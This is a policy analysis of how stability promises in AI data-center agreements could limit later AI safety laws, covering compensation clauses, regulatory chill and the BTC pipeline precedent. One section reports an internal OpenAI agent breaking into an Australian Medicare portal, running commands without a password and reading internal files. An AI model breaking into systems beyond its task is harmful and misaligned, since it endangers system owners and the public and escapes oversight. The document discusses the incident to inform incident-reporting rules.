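The assumed reporting cost covers staff who prepare and file reports, but a duty to search for incidents could cost far more than a duty to report those a company already knows about. OpenAI has said that it was spending over $500,000 a day on a review of possible incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 dedicated chips. At $500,000 a day, the $5 million would last ten days, and a full year would cost about $183 million. The review is a poor guide to the annual cost at one site, however, because it covers OpenAI's operations worldwide and includes a backlog of old records.

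An economic-equilibrium clause normally covers only the costs that the new law adds. OpenAI began its review without an Australian law requiring it, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the share of the company's computing used for improving alignment, or making models act as intended, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage." If a law required the example site to use 10% of its computing for such work, the cost would be $600 million a year, with a present value of $5.7 billion. A company that already spent that much voluntarily would have little or no claim. It could argue that the law had removed its freedom to cut the spending later, but it would have to prove that it would have made the cut.

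### How leases and cloud contracts divide the cost

Private contracts between companies can divide the cost of complying with a safety law, but they do not change who is legally liable. Besides dividing the cost of new regulation, data-center contracts now set out how the parties will approve budgets for meeting it, according to A&O Shearman. Some include tables that list, for each type of rule, which tasks belong to each party and which they share. If a regulator fines the owner for poor security, the owner must still pay even if the lease made the tenant responsible, although it may be able to recover the money from the tenant.

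Suppose a new law makes the owner of the 500-megawatt site pay the $60 million annual cost of inspections. If the lease lets the owner recover 70% from its tenant, the owner bears $18 million a year, which has a present value of $170 million. An economic-equilibrium clause that counts what the tenant pays would limit what the state owes to $170 million. Under a clause that ignores the tenant's payments, the owner could claim the present value of the full cost, $566 million. A government that negotiates the clause before the owner signs its leases therefore does not yet know how much of the cost the owner will bear.

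Costs can also reach the owner through its customers. A guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, describes how banks and other regulated customers pass their legal duties on to data-center operators through contracts. AI developers can do the same. If a security law required a developer to protect its model weights, the developer could demand stronger doors and more guards as a condition of renewing its lease. A stabilization clause would not protect the owner from that demand, because it binds only the state. The owner might still try to claim the expense from the state, but the state could answer that the owner had agreed to it in a private contract.

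The tenant's departure could be a more serious loss. The Mondaq guide reports that tenants increasingly obtain a right to terminate their contracts after a change in law, and that changes in US export controls are a particular concern. In one emerging arrangement, the parties first suspend the contract or look for a workaround, and the tenant can leave only if they fail to find one. A developer with a termination right could respond to a strict new testing law by moving its work to another country.

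The owner would then lose $900 million a year in rent because of a law that never applied to it. A full freezing clause would help little, since the owner would have no new duty to be exempted from. A broad economic-equilibrium clause could be worth more, because it protects the owner's returns as well as its legal position. If finding a new tenant took a year, the owner's claim could exceed the cost of thirty years of inspections.

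The state could answer that claim in several ways. The owner may have agreed to the termination right, and some stabilization clauses require the investor to limit its losses. Where power is scarce, a finished building with a grid connection should not stay empty for long. The tenant may also owe a fee for leaving early. The Mondaq guide describes older standard contracts, which lasted five to ten years and set fees of up to 100% of the minimum remaining charges. Operators are now losing that protection, especially when they lease to hyperscalers, which can negotiate smaller fees because they rent so much capacity.

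A halt order could put the owner in breach of the lease. BCLP describes guarantees of power and cooling 99.999% of the time, which allow about five minutes of interruption a year. If a regulator made the owner cut the power for 60 days, the owner would breach that guarantee unless the lease excused government orders. If the regulator instead ordered the tenant to stop a training run, the power and cooling would stay on and the owner would not be in breach. The owner would also have much less to claim from the state in that case, as long as the tenant kept paying rent.

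### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. According to documents released in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

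OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the company emailed a government address that collects security tips from the public, explaining that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

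Staff saw the email the next day and took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and raised the matter with its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI thus notified the government 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its own security team recorded it. A rule like New York's, which gives companies 72 hours to report once they determine that an incident has occurred, could have moved the notice up to mid-August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had a record of the breach. To shorten that period, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach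 without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI has since improved its monitoring and notified the state of New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory disclosure. The federal government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, including one to consider time limits for reporting misaligned behavior and hacking by AI agents. It plans to introduce its AI standards in parliament in 2027, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

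Suppose the law passes and a similar agent then breaks into another government website. Suppose also that the agent runs in an Australian data center where OpenAI is the tenant and the owner signed a stability agreement before the law passed. Nothing suggests that the real agent ran in such a data center.

#### Tax-only clause

OpenAI would have to report the incident at its own expense. The clause could matter only if Australia also charged AI companies a fee to fund the new regulator, the fee counted as a tax, and OpenAI was among the protected companies.

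#### Full freezing clause

If the clause protected only the owner, OpenAI would still have to report the breach. If it also protected tenants, OpenAI could argue that the new duty did not apply to agents running at that site. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have to report the same breach only if the agent had run in a data center without such a clause.

According to Piper Alderman, the planned protections will apply to every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. The government would therefore have a good argument that the duty comes from OpenAI's business in the country as a whole, which a promise about one project would not obviously cover. That argument would be weaker if the final law put the duty on whoever ran the computing at each site.

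A freezing clause would not excuse the hacking itself, because criminal laws in force at signing, including those against breaking into computers, would continue to apply. But the review recommended considering a new offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The wording of a clause that froze all law could exempt a protected developer from that offense. It is hard to imagine an Australian court accepting that exemption, though a foreign tribunal might have to decide whether the state owed damages.

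#### Full economic-equilibrium clause

OpenAI would have to report the incident, and the state would owe compensation only if the clause protected OpenAI. The notice would cost very little, so most of the expense would come from continuous monitoring, which the state could point out OpenAI had adopted voluntarily before the law existed. Kwon's support for mandatory disclosure would not waive OpenAI's contractual right, but it would make a large claim harder to justify.

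A penalty for reporting late should also fall outside the clause, because these clauses typically cover the cost of complying with a new law, not penalties for breaking it. If the clause excluded foreseeable laws, the signing date could decide whether it covered a reporting duty. A company that signed after the announcement of November 10, 2026, could hardly claim that the duty was unforeseeable.

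#### If the agent ran abroad

If the agent ran on servers in another country, Australia's promise to a local data center would be irrelevant. The other country's promises could not limit Australian law, so Australia could still demand a report from OpenAI as a condition of doing business in Australia. But Australia has no authority to enter a building abroad, so it would need the host government's help to examine the servers. That government might have signed a full freezing clause that exempted the site from any inspection powers adopted later.

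## The argument that stability promises tie a host's hands

A host government that signs a stabilization clause usually keeps its power to legislate but may have to pay for using it. The case against such promises for AI data centers is therefore mainly about deterrence. It has four premises:

1. When the host signs, it cannot specify the AI safety duties it will later need.
2. The promise covers those duties.
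3. The cost of compensation, or the threat of a claim, deters the host from adopting them.
4. The host has no equally good way around the promise.

If all four are true, the host ends up with weaker safety rules than it would otherwise have chosen.

### What a host can know when it signs

The stability promises made or offered to data centers last from eight years in Frederick County to 30 in Argentina. AI safety law is recent. The EU's duties on developers of the most powerful models took effect in August 2025, and comparable laws in California and South Korea followed in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027. If a host had signed a 30-year promise in November 2023, when governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and had then copied any of these laws on the day that law took effect, the promise would still have had more than 26 years to run.

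Governments have also reversed themselves quickly. President Biden's order on reporting large training runs, signed in October 2023, lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it. Technical thresholds can become outdated just as fast. EU negotiators settled on the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in December 2023, when very few models had reached it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that had.

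The best reply is that a host can name a subject in the contract without knowing what rules it will later make. Biden's order already dealt with training runs, safety-test results and the security of model weights. A government signing a contract that month could have kept its freedom to legislate on all three, though it could not yet have written the rules. So the first premise is true of the content of future duties but mostly false of their subjects.

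Some subjects would still have been hard to foresee. Since the OpenAI breach in Australia, a host might want companies to monitor their own internal agents for break-ins, a duty few contract drafters would have thought to list in 2023. If a contract exempted only "testing of models before release" from its stability promise, the exemption would not cover that duty.

### How far existing promises go

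The second premise is false for most data-center deals whose terms are public, because their promises cover only local rules or taxes. One exception is Argentina's proposed guarantee of uninterrupted operation, which could hinder an order to halt computing.

A stabilization clause does tie a host's hands if it covers all law and protects the company that must comply with the new rule. Shemberg found 65 contracts with a stabilization clause outside the OECD group, and in at least 31 of them the clause covered all law. Those contracts predate the AI boom, and nobody outside the negotiations can check how many confidential data-center agreements contain similar wording. The clearest example would be an agreement of this kind with a hyperscaler that trains models in its own building.

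### Regulatory chill

Regulatory chill is a government's decision to drop, delay or weaken a rule because it fears an investor's claim. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government dropped a rule for this reason or because the rule was bad. Kelsey's *Regulatory Chill* (2018) distinguishes a direct form, in which a company threatens to sue over a particular proposal, from a systemic form, in which officials routinely consider the risk of claims when they vet proposals. Kelsey draws on case studies by the political scientist Kyla Tienhaara, who found that governments worried about the cost of losing, their reputation among investors, and their own bad experiences with earlier cases.

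A rough calculation shows how much an express promise adds to that fear. *Political Risk and International Investment Law* (Moehlecke and Wellhausen 2022) reports that defending a claim costs a state nearly $5 million on average and that investors have won damages in about 30% of concluded treaty cases. In the 500-megawatt example, thirty years of pre-release testing had a present value of $57 million. If the company had only a treaty claim with average odds, the state's expected cost would be 0.3 × $57 million + $5 million, or about $22 million. If the state had promised full compensation, it would owe the $57 million and perhaps spend another $5 million contesting the claim.

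The 30% figure covers claims of every kind and excludes settlements, and a host defending a general safety law would probably do better than average. Even so, most research on regulatory chill concerns treaties, where payment is uncertain, so it may understate the deterrent effect of a contract that makes payment nearly certain.

#### New Zealand's wait

Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packs, and its law took effect in December 2012, even though Philip Morris Asia had given notice of an investment claim. New Zealand said in March 2011 that it would consider doing the same, but its nearly identical law did not take effect until March 2018.

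In February 2013 New Zealand's prime minister, John Key, called it prudent to wait for the outcome of any legal action in Australia, according to RNZ's *Govt confirms plan to legislate for plain packaging* (2013). Tobacco Reporter's *Multinationals oppose plain packs plan but applaud 'pragmatic' postponement* (2013) reports that Philip Morris International welcomed the delay. Tobacco companies also exaggerated the legal danger. Tribunals normally award only money, but Kelsey quotes British American Tobacco's New Zealand company telling a parliamentary committee that it would be entitled to an award requiring repeal of the law, compensation or both.

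Besides the investor's claim, New Zealand was watching a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute in which several governments had challenged Australia's law. In December 2013 a cabinet committee tied the timing of the New Zealand law to the WTO proceedings. Philip Morris Asia lost its case in December 2015, but the NZ Herald reported that the bill would stay on hold for the WTO dispute. Parliament resumed work on it in June 2016, before the WTO panel's decision was known. The government had also been lukewarm about the law from the start, three months before Philip Morris Asia filed its claim.

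Kelsey concludes that trade and investment agreements, industry lobbying and the government's preference for light regulation together delayed the law but did not stop it. She was not neutral, having been an expert for the claimants in a New Zealand case against a proposed trade agreement, but her timeline rests largely on cabinet papers. New Zealand's only active bilateral investment treaty, with Hong Kong, expressly preserved public-health measures that were not arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory. The government still delayed the law, which should worry drafters of safety exceptions.

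#### Evidence across countries

Carolina Moehlecke tested whether New Zealand's behavior was typical. In her dissertation, *Information and risk*, she compared anti-smoking policies that companies had challenged in international cases with similar unchallenged policies, using monthly data for 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. The challenged policies spread more slowly while the cases were pending. Her interviews suggested that governments with little experience of arbitration were waiting to learn how risky the policies were. Once the cases ended, developed countries promptly adopted the policies, but developing countries did not.

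Moehlecke's 2020 article reached a similar conclusion. According to Moehlecke and Wellhausen's summary, it shows that claims discourage other states from adopting the disputed rule but not other rules, and that the effect is short-lived except in developing countries, where it lasts longer. They also cite a 2021 study by Berge and Berger that found a stronger chilling effect on environmental rules in developed states with capable bureaucracies. The two findings may be compatible, since officials must know about a legal risk before it can deter them, and a poorer state that does know has less money to cover a loss.

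Nobody has yet won or lost a claim over an AI safety rule, so the first host to face one would have as little information as governments had during the tobacco cases and, on this explanation, the same reason to wait. With an economic-equilibrium clause that set out a clear formula, the host could estimate roughly what it owed and would no longer have that reason to wait, but it would still have to pay.

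Some governments back down only after an investor sues. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, examined 809 treaty claims filed between 1987 and 2017 and identified a specific disputed regulation in 371. States had since changed about 24% of those regulations in the investor's favor, 20 of them after winning the case. Governments also change rules after elections or because the rules work badly, so the share changed because of the claims is probably lower.

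The three researchers argue that states are more likely to give way to companies that can disrupt the host's place in international production. If so, a company's economic weight, rather than its legal rights, may determine whether a state gives way. A hyperscaler that can withhold the next set of chips has plenty of economic weight. The researchers also excluded claims that a state had broken a contract, which are the claims a stabilization clause would produce.

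#### Climate policy and the skeptics

Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, warns that fossil-fuel companies could copy the tobacco industry's tactics and slow climate policy even in countries they had not sued. A company would not need to win, since a long and expensive case could make other governments hesitate. She bases this prediction on the companies' incentives and past cases, and does not measure how many climate rules the threat has stopped.

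Skeptics of regulatory chill point out that Philip Morris lost against both Australia and Uruguay. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) treats the second defeat as further evidence against the idea. But these defeats don't settle whether other governments held back from regulating before they knew the outcomes.

Research on Canada offers better grounds for doubt. In her doctoral thesis, *A Chilling Effect?* (2014), Côté asked whether investment agreements had held back health, safety and environmental rules. In a later summary, *Is It Chilly Out There?*, she called the empirical support for this effect in Canada weak. In a 2018 article, also titled *A chilling effect?*, she explains that Canadian regulators were generally unaware of the agreements or the possibility of a claim, despite numerous cases against the country.

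Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott, who also studied Canada, reached a different conclusion. According to Kelsey, the Ontario policy makers they interviewed said that ministries had changed how they made decisions because of possible claims, and that trade lawyers had gained influence over other ministries' proposals. Côté's regulators may not have known about the risk because trade officials dealt with it later in vetting. Either way, a regulator who has never heard of a confidential data-center agreement will not be deterred by it, and the finance ministry may then receive an unexpected claim.

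Garcia Sanchez's *Defrosting Regulatory Chill* (2023) analyzes 25 years of energy investment disputes and challenges the conventional view that the threat of claims deters governments from regulating. Dispute data can't fully capture any such effect, because a government that drops a rule early usually never faces a claim over it.

#### What the evidence can show about AI

None of these studies involves an AI rule, and nearly all concern treaties. They also cannot include proposals that officials quietly dropped. Their most consistent finding is delay. New Zealand, for example, took more than four years longer than Australia over the same tobacco law. Delay may matter more for AI than for tobacco, because nearly all the AI safety law described above took shape in about three years.

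Recent behavior suggests that many hosts are not yet deterred from making new rules. Australia announced new duties for frontier AI companies in November 2026 while it was trying to attract their data centers. In September, Thailand asked the operators of 49 data centers under construction to pause while it wrote new rules, mainly on power and water. Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* reports that the government could not force them to stop but planned to apply the rules to these projects too, after an adjustment period. If any of the 49 has a stability promise, Thailand could be an early test of what such promises do.

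### Pressure without a clause

A company can also put pressure on a host by threatening not to build. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its planned British computing project. OpenAI said it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Its statement did not specify which regulation or mention AI safety. Bloomberg linked the pause to spending cuts before a planned stock-market listing, although Financier Worldwide's *Gigawatts and gridlock* (2026), written by Quinn Emanuel lawyers, notes that OpenAI had just raised a record $122 billion.

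Other recent delays fit the argument even less well. The developer Energy North dropped its 2028 start date for a campus in Australia's Northern Territory after the environmental regulator suspended its own deadline for a decision. A company vice-president said of the date that "we're no longer working to it," according to The Business Times' *Australian outback data centre pulls timeline after regulator stalls*. He said the project was unfazed and did not complain about AI rules. In Queensland, the state government, not the developer, halted the assessment of a campus where Anthropic plans to be the main tenant, according to Head Topics' *Queensland Delays Anthropic Data Centre Assessment Amidst Public Opposition*.

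The strongest objection to this argument is that a company can threaten not to build. A host that refuses a stability promise may lose the data center, and it cannot inspect a building in another country. A site with frozen law is still subject to the laws in force at signing, which could be better than nothing for a middle power with little other influence over AI developers.

This objection holds only if the promise brings in the investment, and the evidence from treaties gives little support for that. Moehlecke and Wellhausen cite a review of 2,017 estimates from 74 studies, which found that investment treaties had a negligible effect or none on foreign investment. Brazil has never ratified a treaty that allows investor-state arbitration, yet it was the sixth-largest recipient of foreign investment in 2020. A contract written for one project may influence an investor more than a treaty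 does, especially if lenders insist on it. But lenders mostly care about tax, power and permits, and a host could keep those stable without promising anything about AI safety.

### Rules that avoid the site

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which duty the host wants to impose. A host can require pre-release tests and incident reports from whoever sells AI services in the country, as the EU does, and so largely avoid any stability promise it made about a single data center. Applying the same rules to models trained at home and abroad also helps the host answer a claim of discrimination.

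Rules on sellers have two weaknesses. First, a company can leave the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release an AI model that handles images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and a country with a smaller market has less bargaining power. Second, some dangerous systems are never sold. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian portal was internal, so a rule limited to commercial products would not have covered it. Australia plans to cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, which could solve this. But a company that trained models there for its own use and sold nothing locally might argue that its data center was its only connection to Australia.

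The investor's home state can also set rules, and the host's promise does not bind that state. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive advanced American chips more easily if they accepted security and reporting conditions. An operator could not use a stability promise from its host to escape those conditions. The host would not control them, however, and they were meant mainly to keep chips from US rivals. A host that wanted to know about accidents on its own soil would depend on what the US government chose to share, and a new US president could end the program.

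An international agreement would give hosts a common standard, so that a company could not bargain for better terms by setting hosts against each other. It would not by itself release a state from a contract it had already signed. The host would normally have to pass a law to carry out the agreement, and that law could trigger the contract's stabilization clause. Romania changed its rules to join the EU and still had to compensate the investors in *Micula*. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, sets general principles and leaves the specific duties largely to each country, so it offers a host little help for now.

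All three routes are weakest for duties carried out at the site. A rule on sales is a poor substitute when a host needs to count the chips in a building, check its locks or cut its power. For these duties, the argument against stability promises remains strong if the promise is broad and protects the owner or operator.

### Renegotiation

A host can also ask the company to change the contract. Governments and companies renegotiate so often that a thirty-year contract is rarely final. José Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, studied more than 1,000 Latin American infrastructure contracts from 1985 to 2000 in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). The parties had renegotiated about 30% of them, including more than half of those in transport, usually within a few years. In most cases the company had asked for the change, which gives governments a chance to ask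 for something in return.

Extractive contracts show what a host can gain by revisiting a stability promise and how the attempt can go wrong. In one African mining concession from Shemberg's sample, renegotiation narrowed a full freeze to fiscal matters. In 2008, Zambia's parliament instead overrode agreements that had promised copper companies stable taxes, and it introduced a windfall tax. The government withdrew the tax the next year, after copper prices had fallen and the companies had objected.

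States can also revise their commitments on a large scale. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* counts about 300 investment treaties that governments have renegotiated or ended. Those treaties were with other governments, though, while the other party to a host-government agreement is a company that profits from the existing terms.

A data-center host will have the most bargaining power when the company needs something new, such as a second hall or more electricity. Carnegie estimates that a one-year delay at a 100-megawatt site would cost more than $500 million, which is close to the $566 million that thirty years of inspections would cost the larger example site. A host that could connect a new hall a year sooner might therefore obtain the right to inspect the whole campus without paying for it. Hosts with scarce electricity to offer are better placed to do this than hosts that have already given a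 developer everything it needs.

Renegotiation takes time and requires the company's consent. It suits duties that a host can plan over several years, such as inspections and security standards. It does not help in an emergency, when a regulator wants to stop a training run that day and the company can refuse to discuss the contract.

### Safety as a pretext

Investors can reasonably object that governments could abuse more freedom to regulate. A government in an obsolescing bargain has a motive to find excuses to improve its terms, and "AI safety" is vague enough to justify almost anything. A ministry could order a halt, then offer to lift it in exchange for cheaper computing or a share of the project. It could also write security standards that only domestic firms can meet. South Korea's cloud certification scheme, which keeps foreign providers out of some government work, shows how hard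 it is to separate security from protection of local companies.

The danger is real, but a promise that freezes all law is broader than it needs to be. The company's legitimate complaint is about rules that target it or are adopted in bad faith, and a clause can protect it from those without covering ordinary safety laws. Most of the contracts Shemberg found in OECD countries worked this way. Tribunals can also test a government's stated reasons, as two did with India's security defense in the Devas cases.

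A host's behavior can also show whether a safety rule is a pretext. A government that applies the same testing duty to its own companies and publishes its reasons is unlikely to be using the duty to get better terms. If it offers to waive the duty for money, the investor has good evidence that the duty was never about safety. Behavior is least revealing in urgent halts, when officials may have to act on secret intelligence and explain themselves later. An independent reviewer with access to that intelligence could protect the company better than a clause that freezes the law, while still letting the regulator act first.

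Companies can use pretexts as well. The tobacco companies threatened New Zealand with a remedy that tribunals rarely order, and OpenAI, in its statement on Stargate UK, cited both regulation and energy costs without explaining how much either mattered. When a company warns that a safety rule will drive investment away, the host can reasonably ask which rule the company means and what that rule would cost.

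## Clauses that leave room for later safety rules

A host government can avoid much of this conflict by exempting safety rules from the stabilization clause when it signs. Narrowing a broad clause later requires the company's cooperation. The oil companies behind the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan (BTC) pipeline cooperated in 2003, and the documents are public.

### The pipeline's original agreements

The BTC pipeline runs 1,760 kilometers from Azerbaijan's Caspian coast through Georgia to the Turkish port of Ceyhan. Smith (2004) put its construction cost at $2.95 billion in *The BTC Pipeline Case Study*. The three countries signed a treaty about the project in 1999, and in 2000 each signed a host-government agreement with a group of oil companies led by BP, as The Corner House's *BTC legal agreements* records.

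Azerbaijan's *Host Government Agreement* (2000) lasts for 40 years from the first oil shipment, and the companies can extend it twice, by ten years each time. It prevails over every national law except the constitution. If a change in law reduced the project's value, the authorities had to "take all actions available to them to restore the Economic Equilibrium." The duty covered general laws as well as laws aimed at the pipeline, and expressly included those on health, safety and the environment. A new treaty, a court's new interpretation or an authority's failure to act could also count as a change in law. The benefits extended to contractors and others taking part in the project.

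A separate article barred officials from interrupting the flow of oil on safety or security grounds unless continued operation created "an imminent, material threat." Even then, they could act only to the extent and for the time needed to remove the threat. The companies could end the agreement at any time, while the government could do so only in a few cases, such as a knowing and persistent breach.

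Amnesty International UK's *Human rights on the line* (2003) examined the nearly identical Turkish agreement. It mainly argued that the agreement put a price on human rights. Turkey remained bound by its human rights treaties, but each improvement in the law could disturb the project's economic equilibrium and require compensation. Amnesty predicted that Turkey would hesitate to ratify new treaties, or would exempt the pipeline from them. The report gave no example of a law that Turkey had dropped, which is unsurprising because the pipeline had not yet been built.

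Amnesty's criticism of the "imminent" threat test had firmer support. The European Court of Human Rights had found that Turkey violated the right to life after gas built up slowly on a site and exploded. A state therefore had to take precautions well before a danger became imminent, but the agreement discouraged it from doing so. The same test would suit AI badly, because a regulator that learned a model could break into hospital networks would want to act before the model did so.

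### The undertaking of 2003

In May 2003 BTC Co, the company the oil firms had set up to own the pipeline, issued a joint statement with the three governments. They rejected the critics' reading of the agreements and said the project's environmental standards would evolve with those of the European Union. Amnesty wanted a binding commitment and had proposed a clause under which nothing in the agreement could make it "more difficult for Turkey to satisfy its international human rights obligations."

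After months of talks with Amnesty, BTC Co signed a deed poll on September 22, 2003. A deed poll is a document in English law that binds only the party that signs it. Shemberg quotes its two main promises:

- The company would accept that health, safety, environmental and human rights standards change with national law. The limit was the strictest of EU standards, the World Bank standards named in the project agreements, and the applicable labor and human rights treaties.
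- The company would not seek compensation for government action "reasonably required" by a treaty on human rights, labor, health, safety or the environment. This included treaties that the state joined later.

The deed did not change the text of the host-government agreements, and the economic-equilibrium clause still protected the companies against new taxes and other economic laws. But if BTC Co claimed compensation for a safety law that a treaty required, the government could use the deed as a defense. The companies behind a parallel gas pipeline signed a similar undertaking in 2005. It removed a protection in one of their contracts, which had required the state to compensate them for new labor laws until at least 2016, even where those laws only matched EU standards.

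In the clauses as Shemberg quotes them, the company must follow a new national safety law that stays within EU standards, but it clearly gives up compensation only if a treaty reasonably requires the law. A law that met EU standards but that no treaty required could still lead to a dispute over who pays.

In the Baku Ceyhan Campaign's *Statement in response to the BTC Human Rights Undertaking* (2003), five campaign groups objected that Turkey still could not freely adopt stricter rules than the EU's, although every EU member could. They also noted that the undertaking gave no direct rights to people living along the route and did not bind Turkey, which could still cite the original agreement as a reason not to enforce its own laws. The groups asked why the parties had not removed the clause if the company no longer intended to use it.

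A deed poll was practical because the company could sign it alone, without three governments reopening agreements that had the force of law. Amnesty welcomed the deed but called it an "after-the-fact" correction and argued that future agreements should deal with these issues from the start.

Smith, whose account the pipeline company published, credits the talks with Amnesty. Pressure on lenders probably mattered too. Campaign groups were urging the International Finance Corporation not to finance the project, and the corporation's board approved loans of up to $250 million six weeks after the company signed. Large data centers rely mostly on private lenders and hyperscalers' own cash, so campaigners would have less influence over these projects.

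The campaigners also complained to the UK National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office concluded that the company had negotiated appropriately and had not undermined the governments' ability to deal with serious threats. According to its page, *Corner House complaint to UK NCP about Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan (BTC) Pipeline*, the office issued its final statement in 2007 and a revised one in 2011, both after the undertaking. The finding is therefore little evidence of how the original clause would have worked without the undertaking.

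A similar deed could help a country that has already given a data center too broad a stability promise. OpenAI, for example, publicly supports mandatory incident reporting in Australia but could reverse that position. If it held a stability promise, a deed would make the position binding. But the pipeline deed's wording would exempt few AI safety rules from such a promise. EU law does not include a power to halt computing, so a host that adopted one would exceed the deed's EU limit, and hardly any treaty yet requires specific AI rules.

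### What the later standards recommend

John Ruggie, for whom Shemberg wrote her study, presented the *Principles for Responsible Contracts* to the UN Human Rights Council in 2011 as a guide for negotiating contracts between states and investors. The fourth of the ten principles allows stabilization clauses, provided they do not interfere with a state's good-faith, non-discriminatory efforts to meet its human rights obligations. The accompanying guidance opposes clauses that exempt investors from non-discriminatory laws reflecting international standards in areas such as health and safety, or that penalize the state financially for introducing them. A full economic-equilibrium clause would therefore conflict with the guidance if it made the state pay for such laws.

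Under the OECD's *Guiding Principles for Durable Extractive Contracts* (2020), investors should expect good-faith changes in non-tax law that are neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. The company bears the cost of complying but can treat it like any other project cost, for example by deducting it from taxable profit. If a new law makes the project unviable, the two sides have to discuss the contract in good faith and may renegotiate it.

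At a 25% tax rate, a data center that spent $60 million a year on inspections would save $15 million in taxes and pay the other $45 million itself. Under a full economic-equilibrium clause, the state would cover all $60 million.

The International Bar Association's *Model Mining Development Agreement* (2011) is an optional template with sample wording from existing contracts. It limits stabilization to fiscal terms, so changes to environmental, labor and safety laws still apply to the mine.

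The OECD principles, the bar association's model and the UN principles bind no one unless a contract or statute adopts them. The OECD principles cover only oil, gas and mining, and the bar association's model covers only mines. The UN principles apply to contracts between states and investors in any industry, including data centers. No public data-center agreement appears to cite any of the three, but some local deals have similar effects. Illinois requires CyrusOne to obey all applicable laws, and Maryland's statute exempts essential health and safety laws from the zoning freeze in Frederick County.

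### Narrowing what the promise covers

The simplest way to leave room for later safety rules is to promise stability only for taxes. All six AI safety duties would then apply, though the promise could still block a levy to fund the inspectors, as Argentina's would. Another article of the same contract may still extend the restrictions beyond taxes. The pipeline agreements restricted safety measures in an article on government guarantees, far from the economic-equilibrium clause, and Súper RIGI's guarantee of uninterrupted operation is separate from its promise on taxes.

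A carve-out instead applies the promise to the law in general, except for certain subjects. Shemberg quotes an infrastructure contract from the Middle East or North Africa that excluded laws implementing international standards. It also excluded new technical, environmental, security or policing standards "in adapting to scientific or technical progress." That wording would suit AI rules well, because a host could cite a new model's abilities as the progress its rules were adapting to.

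A rail contract from an OECD country excluded rail safety laws from its stabilization clause. That exception is easier to apply than one for "AI safety" because people roughly agree on what rail safety covers. Governments use "AI safety" to mean preventing cyberattacks, protecting children and reducing bias, among other things, so a carve-out that does not define the term invites a dispute over each new law. A closed list of duties, on the other hand, may omit one that nobody has thought of yet.

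Another option is to require the company to follow an outside standard "as amended," so that its obligations can change without changing the contract. How well this works depends on how well the standard is defined. The Turkish pipeline agreement referred to practices prevailing in the international pipeline industry, but according to Amnesty International UK, BP admitted that no one had ever formulated them. A data-center contract that requires "industry best practice" in AI safety could have the same problem.

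Even a written standard can leave the host unprotected. The pipeline undertaking made EU rules a maximum, so Turkey could have faced a claim if it went further. A standard can also disappear, and a host that had tied its reporting duty to the US rules of October 2023 would have lost its benchmark 15 months later. The contract should therefore make the outside standard a minimum and let the host's own law go beyond it.

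### Limiting the cost and the length

Cost thresholds reduce what the state pays, by an amount that depends on whether the contract applies them to each law separately or to all the laws together. Suppose the 500-megawatt data center from the earlier example pays the first $60 million of compliance costs each year. Under the earlier assumptions, no single law costs more than that in a normal year, so the state owes nothing if the threshold applies to each law separately. If it applies to the combined cost of $81 million, the state owes $21 million a year, with a present value of about $198 million over 30 years.

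Neither method protects the state much from a halt order. The 60-day halt cost the operator $986 million in revenue, so a threshold of $60 million would still leave the state owing $926 million. A government that relies on thresholds needs a separate rule for halts.

The parties can share the cost instead of setting a threshold. In the UK's model contracts, Shemberg notes, each side's share depended partly on whether the cost was a one-off investment or a running expense. The drafters reasoned that a contractor could bear the whole risk if it could pass the cost on to users, as a toll-bridge operator can. Data-center owners can often pass costs on through their leases, which is a good argument for having them bear most of the cost of general rules. That argument is weaker when the tenant has already negotiated a fixed rent.

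Shorter terms limit how long a stabilization clause binds the state. Cameron asks whether such clauses still make sense when governments need flexibility to deal with economic and health problems and climate change. A six-year term would cover roughly one set of chips. Compensation for inspections that begin on the first day would have a present value of $261 million, compared with $566 million over 30 years. The larger benefit is that the state could apply any rule without paying compensation after the six years end.

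A short contract term leaves room for later safety rules only if the renewal terms do too. The pipeline companies could extend their agreement by 20 years just by giving notice. Renewal can also carry an old baseline forward, as when the Latin American power company's renewed contract kept its environmental baseline from the 1990s. A data-center contract could avoid both problems by requiring the state's consent to renewal and setting a new baseline on the renewal date.

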